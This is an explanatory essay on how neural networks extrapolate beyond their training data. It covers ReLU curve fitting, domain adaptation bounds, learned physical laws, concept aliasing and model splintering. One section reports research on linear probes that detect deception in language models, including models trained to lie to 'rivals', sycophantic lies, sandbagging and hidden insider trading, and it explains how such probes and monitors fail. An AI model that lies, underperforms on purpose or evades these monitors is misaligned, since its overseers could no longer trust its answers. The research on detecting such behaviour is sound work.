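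Networks with other kinds of unit extrapolate differently. Rocha and colleagues fitted the same curve with sigmoid units, whose outputs level off in both directions, and the network's predictions flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. They also tried GELUs, smooth variants of the ReLU that are common in language models. A single GELU grows on one side and fades to zero on the other, but the trained network grew on both sides, because fitting a symmetric curve generally takes units facing both ways. At 200 it predicted about 1,100, close to the tangent's 1,191 and far below the curve's 40,000. Of 15 such networks, 14 grew on both sides, and the exception was a poor fit whose units all faced the same way.

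More data inside the training range mainly improves the placement of the kinks. When Rocha and colleagues increased the number of training points from 5 to 150, a network with 12 units went from using 10 kinks to 12, while its error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. Some error always remains, because a straight piece cannot match a curve exactly.

A ReLU network can correctly extrapolate a function made of straight pieces, but only if the training data include all the corners. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated linear functions, which have no corners, well across many training settings. A ReLU network trained on |x| over an interval that includes the corner at zero also extrapolates with essentially no error. Such a network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training on three of them provides no information about where the other 47 are.

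Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its internal computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. This condition is reasonable for unlimited extrapolation but too strict for a regime of validity, which allows some error. For example, the tangent to x² at x = 3 stays within 1% of the curve up to x = 3.33 and within 5% up to about x = 3.86, and the GELU network followed the curve fairly well up to x = 6.

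### Drifting towards a constant

Image and text models often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred photographs, sketches of familiar objects and reviews by new users. As the inputs grew less familiar, the predictions usually moved towards a constant close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each class in the training set, and for a network trained to minimise squared error, it is the average label. If a network fitted to x² on evenly spread points between −3 and 3 behaved this way, it would predict about 3 at x = 30, where the straight-line network predicts 171 and the true value is 900.

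Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers of the network. Training shapes the weights to respond strongly to a few patterns of activation. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce patterns that match these weights poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. They calculated the output that the biases alone would produce, and it closely matched the best constant answer.

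Rocha and colleagues expect outputs to grow linearly in networks with few inputs, no limit on the size of their outputs and no normalisation layers, which rescale activations. They expect outputs to drift towards a constant in networks with many inputs, especially if the outputs are probabilities, which cannot exceed one. Normalisation cannot fully explain the drift, because Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks without it.

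How an input differs from the training data probably matters too. If a network takes a single number as input, moving from 3 to 30 makes a familiar signal ten times larger. Blurring or rotating a photograph mostly changes its pattern, and the weights may respond only weakly to the new pattern. Multiplying every pixel by ten would be more like moving from 3 to 30, since the output of a ReLU network without biases would also grow tenfold.

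The exceptions that Kang and colleagues report fit this account. When they altered images of handwritten digits to fool a classifier, its internal signals grew and its predictions moved away from the constant. The predictions of a network trained to estimate people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but rose when noise was added. The researchers suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

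The training objective determines whether the constant is a safe answer. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each of eleven actions, which were naming each of ten classes and abstaining. The reward was 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for naming a class at random is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network whose predictions drift towards the average rewards will abstain. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training.

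### A bound on error in new conditions

These results describe how networks behave, but they do not limit how wrong a network can be. The best-known limit comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes, trained in one set of conditions (the source) and used in another (the target):

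target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

The source error is the fraction of examples the classifier gets wrong in the old conditions, the source. The divergence, d, measures how much the source and target differ, using the classifiers the learner could have chosen. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of the source examples and some fraction of the target examples, and d is twice the largest possible gap between those two fractions. Estimating d requires examples from both the source and the target, but no labels.

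The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best single classifier for both sets of conditions. If the source error is 2%, ½d is 10% and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 15%.

The proof compares the trained classifier with that best joint classifier. Wherever the trained classifier is wrong in the target, either the joint one is wrong too or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher in the target than in the source, and in the source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The trained classifier's target error is therefore at most the sum of its source error, ½d, and λ, which is the joint classifier's source error plus its target error.

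A large λ means that no concept available to the learner works in both regimes. Suppose a company trains a spam filter on one person's judgements and gives it to a colleague who receives identical mail but would label 30% of it differently. The divergence is zero, but any single filter's error rates for the two users must sum to at least 30%, so λ is at least 0.3. A filter that is perfect for the first person is wrong about 30% of the second person's mail, and more examples from the first person would not help.

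The bound rarely helps locate a boundary, because calculating λ requires target labels, which are usually missing. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) adds that λ is usually intractable to compute for practical model classes and often makes the bound very loose.

The divergence d can also make the bound uninformative. A flexible network can easily tell daytime photographs from night-time ones, so it could have learned either of two classifiers that agree on every daytime photograph and disagree on every night-time one. Then ½d is 1, and the bound allows an error of 100% even if the trained classifier works perfectly at night. A more flexible class of models may contain a better joint classifier, which lowers λ, but it also contains more pairs that can disagree, which raises d.

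Estimating d from a finite sample adds a term that grows with the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class of models can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of one million and a million unlabelled examples from each set of conditions, this term alone is about 21, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) obtains a tighter bound by keeping the trained classifier fixed and searching for one simple alternative classifier that agrees with it as much as possible on source data and disagrees as much as possible on target data. Suppose the trained classifier's source error is 5%, and the alternative disagrees with it on 4% of source examples and 30% of target examples. The bound on target error is then 5% + 30% − 4% = 31%, plus about 3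 points for sampling error with 10,000 examples each from source and target and 99% confidence.

This bound held in almost all their tests on image datasets, and it stayed informative even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. It assumes that the true labels disagree with the classifier's answers no more than the rival does. The method also needs unlabelled examples from the new conditions, whereas physicists can sometimes estimate a breakdown scale without data from beyond it.

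Learning theory gives another reason for caution. Within the training distribution, if a learner can reliably do slightly better than chance on a class of problems, some learner can reach any desired accuracy with enough data. Geisa and colleagues prove that this does not hold outside the training distribution, so an early improvement there from more training data does not show that still more data would be enough to reach the desired accuracy.

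### Recovering a law or fitting a curve

A network that had learned the law behind its data could in principle be right far outside the training range, but accurate prediction within that range does not show that it has learned the law. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object circling a fixed centre at radius 1. The pull on the object could weaken with the square of the distance, as gravity does, or grow in proportion to the distance, as a spring's pull does. With suitable units, both laws give the same orbit at the same speed, so even an endless, perfect recording could not show which law applies.

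If someone releases the object from rest at radius 2, it accelerates inwards at 1/4 under the first law and at 2 under the second. After 0.4 units of time, the predicted positions differ by about 0.14. If measurements have a typical error of 0.1, choosing between the laws from a single reading gives the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. Using the average of ten releases reduces this to less than 2%. Yuan and Liu prove that, under mild conditions, a learner can recover every law in a given class only if, for each pair of laws, some permitted experiment distinguishes them.

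Recovering the law can still take many experiments. If the learner knows only that the law varies smoothly, and the system has four coordinates (such as position and velocity in a plane), halving the typical error takes about 256 times as many experiments.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems with a wide variety of orbits. It predicted the planets' positions in new systems with an R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, to test whether its earlier training had prepared it to learn Newton's law.

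The network's predictions did not follow the law of gravity. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly. The researchers repeated the test with thousands of two-body systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and all five were wrong. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is the mass of one of the bodies, so the force did not depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law from all five samples, which shows that the task was feasible.

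The same group found a similar pattern in networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks nearly always predicted legal moves, but when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned enough about the board to do their training task, but new tasks required knowing more about it.

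Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated the failure with orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn from data which positions were near each other. It learned this only roughly. A linear readout of position from the codes had an R² of 0.86, too coarse for computing distances accurately.

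Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers exact coordinates instead, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. Under Newton's laws, the current and previous positions are enough to work out the next one if the time step is short. They used linear probes to look for the gravitational force and the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse.

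| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When given 100 past positions, the network appears to have fitted an ellipse and continued along it, much as Kepler did, whereas when given only two, its activations encoded the force. The networks with longer histories also predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing a model by its accuracy on the training task would have favoured one that encoded the force less well. An ellipse describes the orbit of a planet bound to a single star, but it stops being correct if another star comes close, while the law of gravity still applies. Liu and colleagues therefore speculate that the force-based network would generalise further, although the force that a probe reads from its activations in ordinary orbits may not remain accurate in unusual ones.

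Vafa and colleagues tested what a network learns readily from further training, while Liu and colleagues tested what its activations already encode. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) objects that adapting a network to test it can corrupt the physics it had encoded. That would make further training a harsh test, though still relevant to anyone who plans to adapt a network to new tasks.

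Changing the law itself is a harder test than changing the orbit. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, note that a model trained on recorded motion may apply the old law when asked about a changed one. They built general physical structure into their model, such as the rule that friction removes energy, and let it learn the details from data. For a change absent from its training, it predicted the effect 2 to 17 times better than a linear model. But when the researchers had not specified how the altered quantity entered the model's equations, its errors were between 7 and a billion times larger than in familiar conditions. Versions given this information succeeded.

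### Broad training and frontier models

Most of these experiments used small networks trained on one narrow task. The leading language models are trained on far more varied material, so many inputs that would be unfamiliar to a narrow network are familiar to them. Vafa and colleagues gave a small version of their test to three of the best models of mid-2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, and had to predict the force at the others without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, even though all three models had surely been trained on many descriptions of Newton's law of gravitation.

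Models have since improved a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI agent can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all of the environments at launch, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. On the older ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3% (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025), and Astra has now scored 95.8%.

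These scores show that neural networks can cope with unfamiliar puzzles of this kind. This may be because the models have become better at working out new rules, or because their developers trained them on so many similar environments that the test is no longer out of distribution. Both probably contributed, but the scores alone can't show how much each did. The 30-point difference between Astra's two results also shows that some of its failures on the standard setup came from how the test connected to the model rather than from a fixed limit on what the model had learned.

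Ben-David and colleagues' theory gives one account of what broad training does. If a learner gives a share α of its weight to examples from the target, the gap between its weighted error and its target error is at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). If ½d + λ is 40%, this limit is 40% with no target examples and 20% when they get half the weight. Broad training reduces the gap by adding the new conditions to the training set, whether or not the network has learned anything that would carry over to them without that training.

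Widening the training range may only move the limit outwards. If the ReLU network trains on x² between −30 and 30, it becomes accurate at 30 and follows the tangent 60x − 900 beyond that point. At 60 it gives 2,700 instead of 3,600, which is 25% too low, the same percentage error that the network trained on the narrower range made at 6. Covering every condition in advance also becomes harder as the number of independent inputs grows. Rocha and colleagues estimate that reducing the error tenfold takes about three times as many straight pieces with one input and about 100,000 times as many with ten.

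Broad training can also give a model access to a method that has no such limit. A language model that writes and runs a short program to square a number will get the right answer for three million as well as for 30. Rocha and colleagues propose that a result inherits the limits of every learned approximation used in computing it, and of no others. In this example, the program's arithmetic is exact however large the number is, but the network still has to select the operation, and it can select squaring when another formula applies.

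## Concepts that coincide in training and separate outside it

A network can learn the wrong formula when its training data fit two formulas equally well. If every rectangle in the data is a square, length squared and length times width both give the area. But for a rectangle 2 cm long and 5 cm wide, length squared gives 4 cm², while length times width gives the correct 10 cm². This problem is called aliasing. Two concepts agree on every training example, so those examples can't be used to tell which one the network has learned.

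Suppose f and g are two ways of labelling inputs, and f(x) = g(x) for every training input x. Any loss computed from the labels is then the same under f as under g, whatever the network's weights. Training on f and training on g are therefore the same optimisation, and from the same random starting point they produce the same network. Held-out test examples can't show which labelling the network has learned if f and g agree on those examples too. On inputs where f and g differ, the network's output depends on its inductive bias.

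This problem differs from noise and from a shortage of data. Errors from careless measurement average out over many squares, but the two formulas still fit equally well. If 1 in 100 rectangles in the source were oblong, a sample of 300 would miss them all about 5% of the time, and a larger sample would probably include some. If the source contains no oblongs, more data from it cannot help.

Aliasing also differs from extrapolation along a known variable. A ReLU network fitted to x² between −3 and 3 gets steadily worse beyond 3, so an input's distance from 3 gives some warning of the error. The sides of the 2-by-5 rectangle may each be well within the training range, with only their combination being new. Checking both sides together would show that the rectangle is unfamiliar, but not which formula the network will apply.

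The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls a problem underspecified when several features, such as colour and shape, each allow perfect accuracy on the training set. Choosing between them takes some knowledge of how people will use the model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes this from cases where the training objective favours a misleading feature because it improves accuracy in training. When the features predict equally well, the objective favours none of them, and the paper found that changing only the random seed could produce networks that rely on different shortcuts.

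### What decides between them

A linear model trained only on squares to predict perimeter as a × length + b × width fits the data perfectly whenever a + b = 4. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, finds the solution with the smallest a² + b² when it starts from zero weights. That solution is a = b = 2, which happens to be correct for every rectangle. But if someone records length in centimetres and width in metres, the algorithm puts nearly all the weight on length, because the length values are a hundred times larger. For a rectangle 20 cm long and 50 cm wide, the model then predicts a perimeter of about 80 cm instead of 140 cm.

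Neural networks can have a similar preference for strong signals. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a simplified network whose training data contain an intended feature of strength β_c and a misleading one of strength β_s. If the misleading feature agrees with the label in a share α of the examples, the network learns it faster at first when

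β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

At α = 95%, the misleading feature has to be only about 11% stronger than the intended one. When the two features are fully aliased (α = 100%), any advantage in strength is enough.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) suggests another tendency. Among networks that fit the training data perfectly, training may favour those that have to memorise the fewest exceptions. In a set of a thousand photographs of boats and trucks, the background might be misleading in 50 and the vehicle too blurred to recognise in 100. A network that relies on the background then has 50 exceptions to memorise, while one that relies on the vehicle has 100, so this tendency would favour the first. If every photograph is clear and every background matches its vehicle, neither network has any exceptions to memorise, and this tendency would not favour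 either.

Developers can influence how much a model relies on a spurious feature, sometimes without meaning to. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) considers a picture in which a truck replaces a boat but the background stays the same. How closely the model's output still follows the old label depends on how simple the background is and on the strength of regularisation, the penalty on large weights. The paper also proves that relying on the background can reduce error on ordinary test data, so a developer who tunes regularisation on such data may increase that reliance.

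### Truth and the prescribed answer

Aliasing makes it harder to find ways to detect deception. Researchers train linear probes to tell from a language model's activations whether something is true, and hope to use them on models that give false answers. If a probe scores below chance on a deceptive model, the model may have hidden the truth or stopped representing it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes another explanation and tests it in a simple game.

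Each trial begins with a prompt that gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit's value. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial. In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning until it lied to the rival every time.

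On ally trials, the secret bit always equals the prescribed answer, so a probe fitted to one is the same as a probe fitted to the other. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer sum to 1.

Take any pair of rival trials in which one has bit 1 and the other bit 0. As a detector of the bit, the probe orders the pair correctly if the bit-1 trial scores higher. As a detector of the prescribed answer, it does so if the bit-0 trial scores higher, because the prescribed answer to a rival is 1 when the bit is 0. Each pair counts towards exactly one of the two AUROCs, and a tie adds half to each, so

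AUROC for the bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

Probes fitted on ally trials at Gemma's final layer had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the bit on rival trials, over three training runs. The AUROCs for the bit and the prescribed answer sum to 1 on these trials, so the same probes scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Probes fitted to the bit on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same rival trials, so the bit could still be decoded from that layer.

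| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | AUROC for the bit, fitted on ally trials | AUROC for the bit, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward with changed step and batch sizes | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward with the original settings | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained by reward | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
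| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to lie | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The probes that scored 0.815 and 0.969 did not invert. Their models had learned to give rivals the same value every time, so about half of those answers were false by chance. The labels on ally trials were still identical, but these probes mostly followed the bit. Even in the inverting models that Jayabahu plotted layer by layer, the ally-fitted probes ranked rival trials perfectly by the bit at some earlier layers and reversed the order only at later ones. The same labels can therefore produce a probe for either concept, depending on the activations it is fitted to.

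Two probes can disagree about the same activations. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions about how to answer rivals. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference wording and kept it fixed, then refitted a second probe on the ally trials for each wording. Under one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so no test on ally trials could have revealed a difference between them. On the same rival trials, the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080.

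The model's behaviour did not explain the refitted probes' scores. The model lied on about 80% of rival trials under two of the wordings, yet the refitted probes scored 0.998 under one and 0.080 under the other. But keeping a probe fixed is not always safer than refitting it. When Jayabahu applied probes fitted on stated bits to a version of the game in which Gemma had to work out the bit, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

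One of the two weaknesses Jayabahu points out in the main comparison is unequal sample size. The probes fitted on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples, while those fitted on ally trials alone had roughly 350. Doubling the ally trials would still have left the labels tied, but without an equal-sized comparison it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating them.

The other weakness is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. In the version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues, probes fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. Probes could read a stated bit by layer 4, so the delay is evidence against simple copying. But no model lied reliably in that version, so it does not replicate the main result.

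Other groups have reported AUROCs of about 0.37 for probes on deceptive models. Jayabahu claims only that a below-chance score is not enough to show that a model no longer represents the truth, and does not claim that aliasing caused those results.

### One direction for truth, or many

If a language model had a single internal direction for truth, a probe might find it from almost any varied set of statements. Marks and Tegmark reported something close to this in 2023, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with those of classifiers that use only the wording. Probes fitted on number comparisons, using both "larger than" and "smaller than", classified Spanish-English translations as correct or incorrect with 97% accuracy, compared with 49% from the wording alone.

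Truth probes fitted only on "larger than" statements did much worse on "smaller than" statements, with accuracy of 7% in a Llama model with 13 billion parameters and 55% in one with 70 billion. A "larger than" statement is true when its first number is bigger, so a probe fitted on these statements can follow the order of the numbers instead of truth. That order gives the wrong answer on "smaller than" statements, and the smaller model's probe had followed it almost entirely.

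Negation produces the same kind of reversal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) fitted probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on negated statements was close to zero, as it would be if the probes detected whether the city and country match. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both forms. For arithmetic and for counting items in a list, a readable truth direction appeared only in later layers.

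*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a similar dependence on depth when the format changes. Its truth probes for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.92 on chat-format text at layer 56, but were at chance between layers 24 and 30. The paper adds that even the successful probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, which usually goes along with truth.

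Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using true and false statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of these subjects transferred well to the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie.

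A probe trained on all the domains together worked well in every one, so a shared direction existed that training on narrower data had not isolated. After removing the shared directions from the activations, Ying and colleagues still found others that were accurate in one domain and near chance elsewhere. They conclude that some directions for truth are general, some are local, and many fall in between.

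The angle between two probes' directions only partly explains how well one transfers to the other's domain. The cosine of the angle accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer between domains, but a version weighted by the covariance of the test activations accounted for 98%. The weighted version is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so directions in which those activations hardly vary have little effect on it. Calculating it requires labels from the new domain to train the second probe, which makes it less useful for predicting transfer than for explaining it.

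Further training can move the directions apart. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter model before chat training, and 0.62 after it. The shared direction may also have little effect on behaviour. When Ying and colleagues shifted a smaller Llama model's activations along each direction, most of the local directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while the shared one reduced it.

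Some researchers have tried to improve transfer by restricting the directions a probe can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and on a scenario in which the model hides insider trading. Probes trained on labelled cases from each test scenario did well using only the 100 principal components, or main directions of variation, of the role-play data, so the activations contained the information needed to detect both behaviours.

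Yoo and Skapars then had a language model describe each component, using the examples that activated it most and least, and rate how likely the component was to generalise. They kept the 19 highest-rated components and trained a new probe on the role-play data alone.

| Probe | Insider trading (AUROC) | Sandbagging (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
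| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labels from the test scenario | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test scenario | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Choosing components by description achieved 78% of the possible improvement on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. Both results come from one model and one training set, so it is hard to say which is more typical.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) chose directions by asking a small Llama model to play honest characters, such as a fact checker, and deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor. They did the same with sycophantic characters and their opposites. Probes limited to the three main directions of variation among the characters transferred better between most pairs of datasets, though some did worse on new cases from the dataset they were trained on. The sycophancy datasets formed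 two groups, and probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. It is unclear whether the groups reflect distinct states in the model or how Mahadik and Skapars built the directions.

Both methods add an inductive bias from outside the labels. They help when the person or language model choosing the directions accurately identifies what deception has in common across situations.

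### Adding cases that separate the candidates

The obvious remedy for aliasing is to add training examples on which the candidate concepts disagree. For example, non-square rectangles separate the two formulas for area, and rival trials separate the secret bit from the prescribed answer. Adding such examples can also help on other kinds of cases, since the probes fitted on both kinds of number comparison also worked on translations.

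Changing the model's inductive bias can sometimes replace the extra data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short inputs to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. The average score over a text and the highest score over any stretch of it largely agree when the text is short, but they can separate as it gets longer. A linear probe that used the average missed 14% of such requests in short inputs and 99% in long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each part of the text, missed 10% in short inputs and 88% in long ones.

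Adding long inputs to the attention probe's training data reduced its miss rate on them to 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues also designed a probe that uses the highest score over short stretches of the input. It missed only 3% of the requests in long inputs, even though it was trained without any long examples. Both solutions depended on knowing that length was the problem.

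Even when one pair of concepts is separated, others can still coincide. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words appear in both harmful requests and harmless ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). On XSTest prompts of kinds held out from training, the probes scored between 0.88 and 0.93, while the best text-only classifier scored 0.73, so the probes had learned something more than the alarming words.

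On prompts from other sources, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful. XSTest controlled for a list of alarming words, but apparently not for everything else that makes a request sound harmful.

The same probes were much more robust to a change of model. Tsatsos applied them unchanged to later models built from the original ones. In the later models, the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The width of a concept's regime of validity can therefore depend on the kind of change.

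A probe sometimes tracks the wrong concept even when cases that separate the two concepts are available. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) compares whether an answer is correct with whether the model that gave it judges it to be correct. These usually agree, but Lu collected mathematics and film questions on which they sometimes conflict. Lu built the simplest probe from the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers in one subject, then tested it on conflicting cases from the other, in four models.

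If the probe detected correctness, it would rank correct answers the model had rejected above wrong answers the model had endorsed. It did the reverse in all eight tests, with an AUROC for correctness between 0.13 and 0.43. The conflicting cases were in its training data, but Lu had not balanced the four combinations of correct or incorrect and endorsed or rejected. When Lu gave the four groups equal weight, so that self-judgement cancelled out, the resulting direction still had a below-chance AUROC for correctness, between 0.17 and 0.44, in every transfer between subjects.

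The results may differ from those in the ally and rival game because the game's prompt stated the bit, while a model that confidently endorses 197 as the answer to 14 × 14 may have no internal state that marks the answer as wrong. If it has no such state, no choice of training examples would let a probe find one. However, Lu's probes were simple differences of averages, and a more flexible classifier might do better. The questions were selected to produce conflicts and confident judgements, so the results do not show how often such errors occur in normal use.

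Even where the information is present, someone has to know which concepts to separate. Jayabahu varied the meanings of the letters to stop the output letter from coinciding with the answer, and included rival trials to separate the answer from the truth, having already identified both ambiguities. The remedy also needed correct labels for cases in which the model lies. A monitor for a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have no such labels. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data possible, but warn that a broadly trained probe may still miss new kinds of deception.

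A computer search might find ambiguities that nobody has named. Good inputs to show a person would be those on which Rosenfeld and Garg's alternative classifier disagrees with the trained one. The person could give the right answer for a 2-by-5 rectangle or a secret bit, because that answer does not depend on which concept the network learned.

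## Values defined on concepts that stop applying

Sometimes people have no right answer about how a concept applies in new conditions, because they settled its meaning only for the conditions they had met. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, give the example of death. Before the twentieth century, doctors could define death as the stopping of the heart, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together. Surgeons then learned to transplant hearts, and patients whose hearts had stopped soon recovered. A police AI that kept the old definition would arrest the surgeons for causing deaths. Death now generally means brain death, and Franklin and colleagues expect that definition to change too if anyone learns to rebuild a damaged brain.

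Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, calls this kind of breakdown "model splintering." He has worked out a formal account of how it affects a goal defined in terms of the old concept.

### Moving to a richer model

In Armstrong's account, a model has three parts, M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, the properties used to describe the world. E is the set of environments, or combinations of feature values, in which the model is valid. Q gives predictions as conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a gas has a certain pressure given its temperature. For Newtonian mechanics, F includes mass and velocity, and E excludes speeds close to that of light. E makes the regime of validity part of the model's definition, though someone still has to find its limits.

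The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P, volume V, temperature T and amount n, where R is a constant. It treats all gases alike. The van der Waals equation,

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

adds two numbers for each gas, a for the attraction between its molecules and b for the space they take up. For one mole (a fixed number of molecules) at 27°C, the two equations give these pressures in bars:

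| Volume | Ideal gas law, any gas | Helium | Nitrogen | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| 1 litre | 24.9 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 22.4 |

At 25 litres, close to atmospheric pressure, the ideal gas law is right to within half a percent. Tanks of helium, nitrogen and carbon dioxide are three separate environments in the new model. A map, q, drops the new model's extra features and takes all three back to a single environment in the old model. The compressed tanks lie outside the old model's range.

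A new model M* = {F*, E*, Q*} is a refinement of M if q reaches every environment in E and the new predictions, translated back through q, are at least as good as the old ones. "Good" can mean accurate, simple or a mix of the two.

Suppose that the old model came with a reward, R. A refactoring of R is a reward R* on the new model that has the same value wherever the old model applied:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every new environment e* that has an old counterpart.

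The equation does not constrain R* anywhere else, but this often causes no trouble. An operator who limits the pressure in a tank can keep the same limit after switching equations. A limit on nRT/V would be equivalent under the ideal gas law, but under the new equation it would be off by 11% for the compressed carbon dioxide. The choice between the two is still clear, because pressure is what bursts tanks. A reward splinters when it has several natural refactorings that disagree about environments the new model allows.

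### Red cubes and blue eggs

Armstrong illustrates this with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. A factory handles rubes, which are smooth red cubes, and bleggs, which are furry blue eggs that glow in the dark. A supervisor who looks only at colour rewards a sorting machine for each red object. The machine can also detect texture, shape and glow, so many other rewards fit the supervisor's labels. Any weighted sum of the numbers of red, smooth, cubic and non-glowing objects gives the same total if the weights add up to one, even if some are negative.

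| What the machine counts | Rube | Blegg | Furry red cube | Rube painted blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cubes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cubes + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | ½ | 2 |

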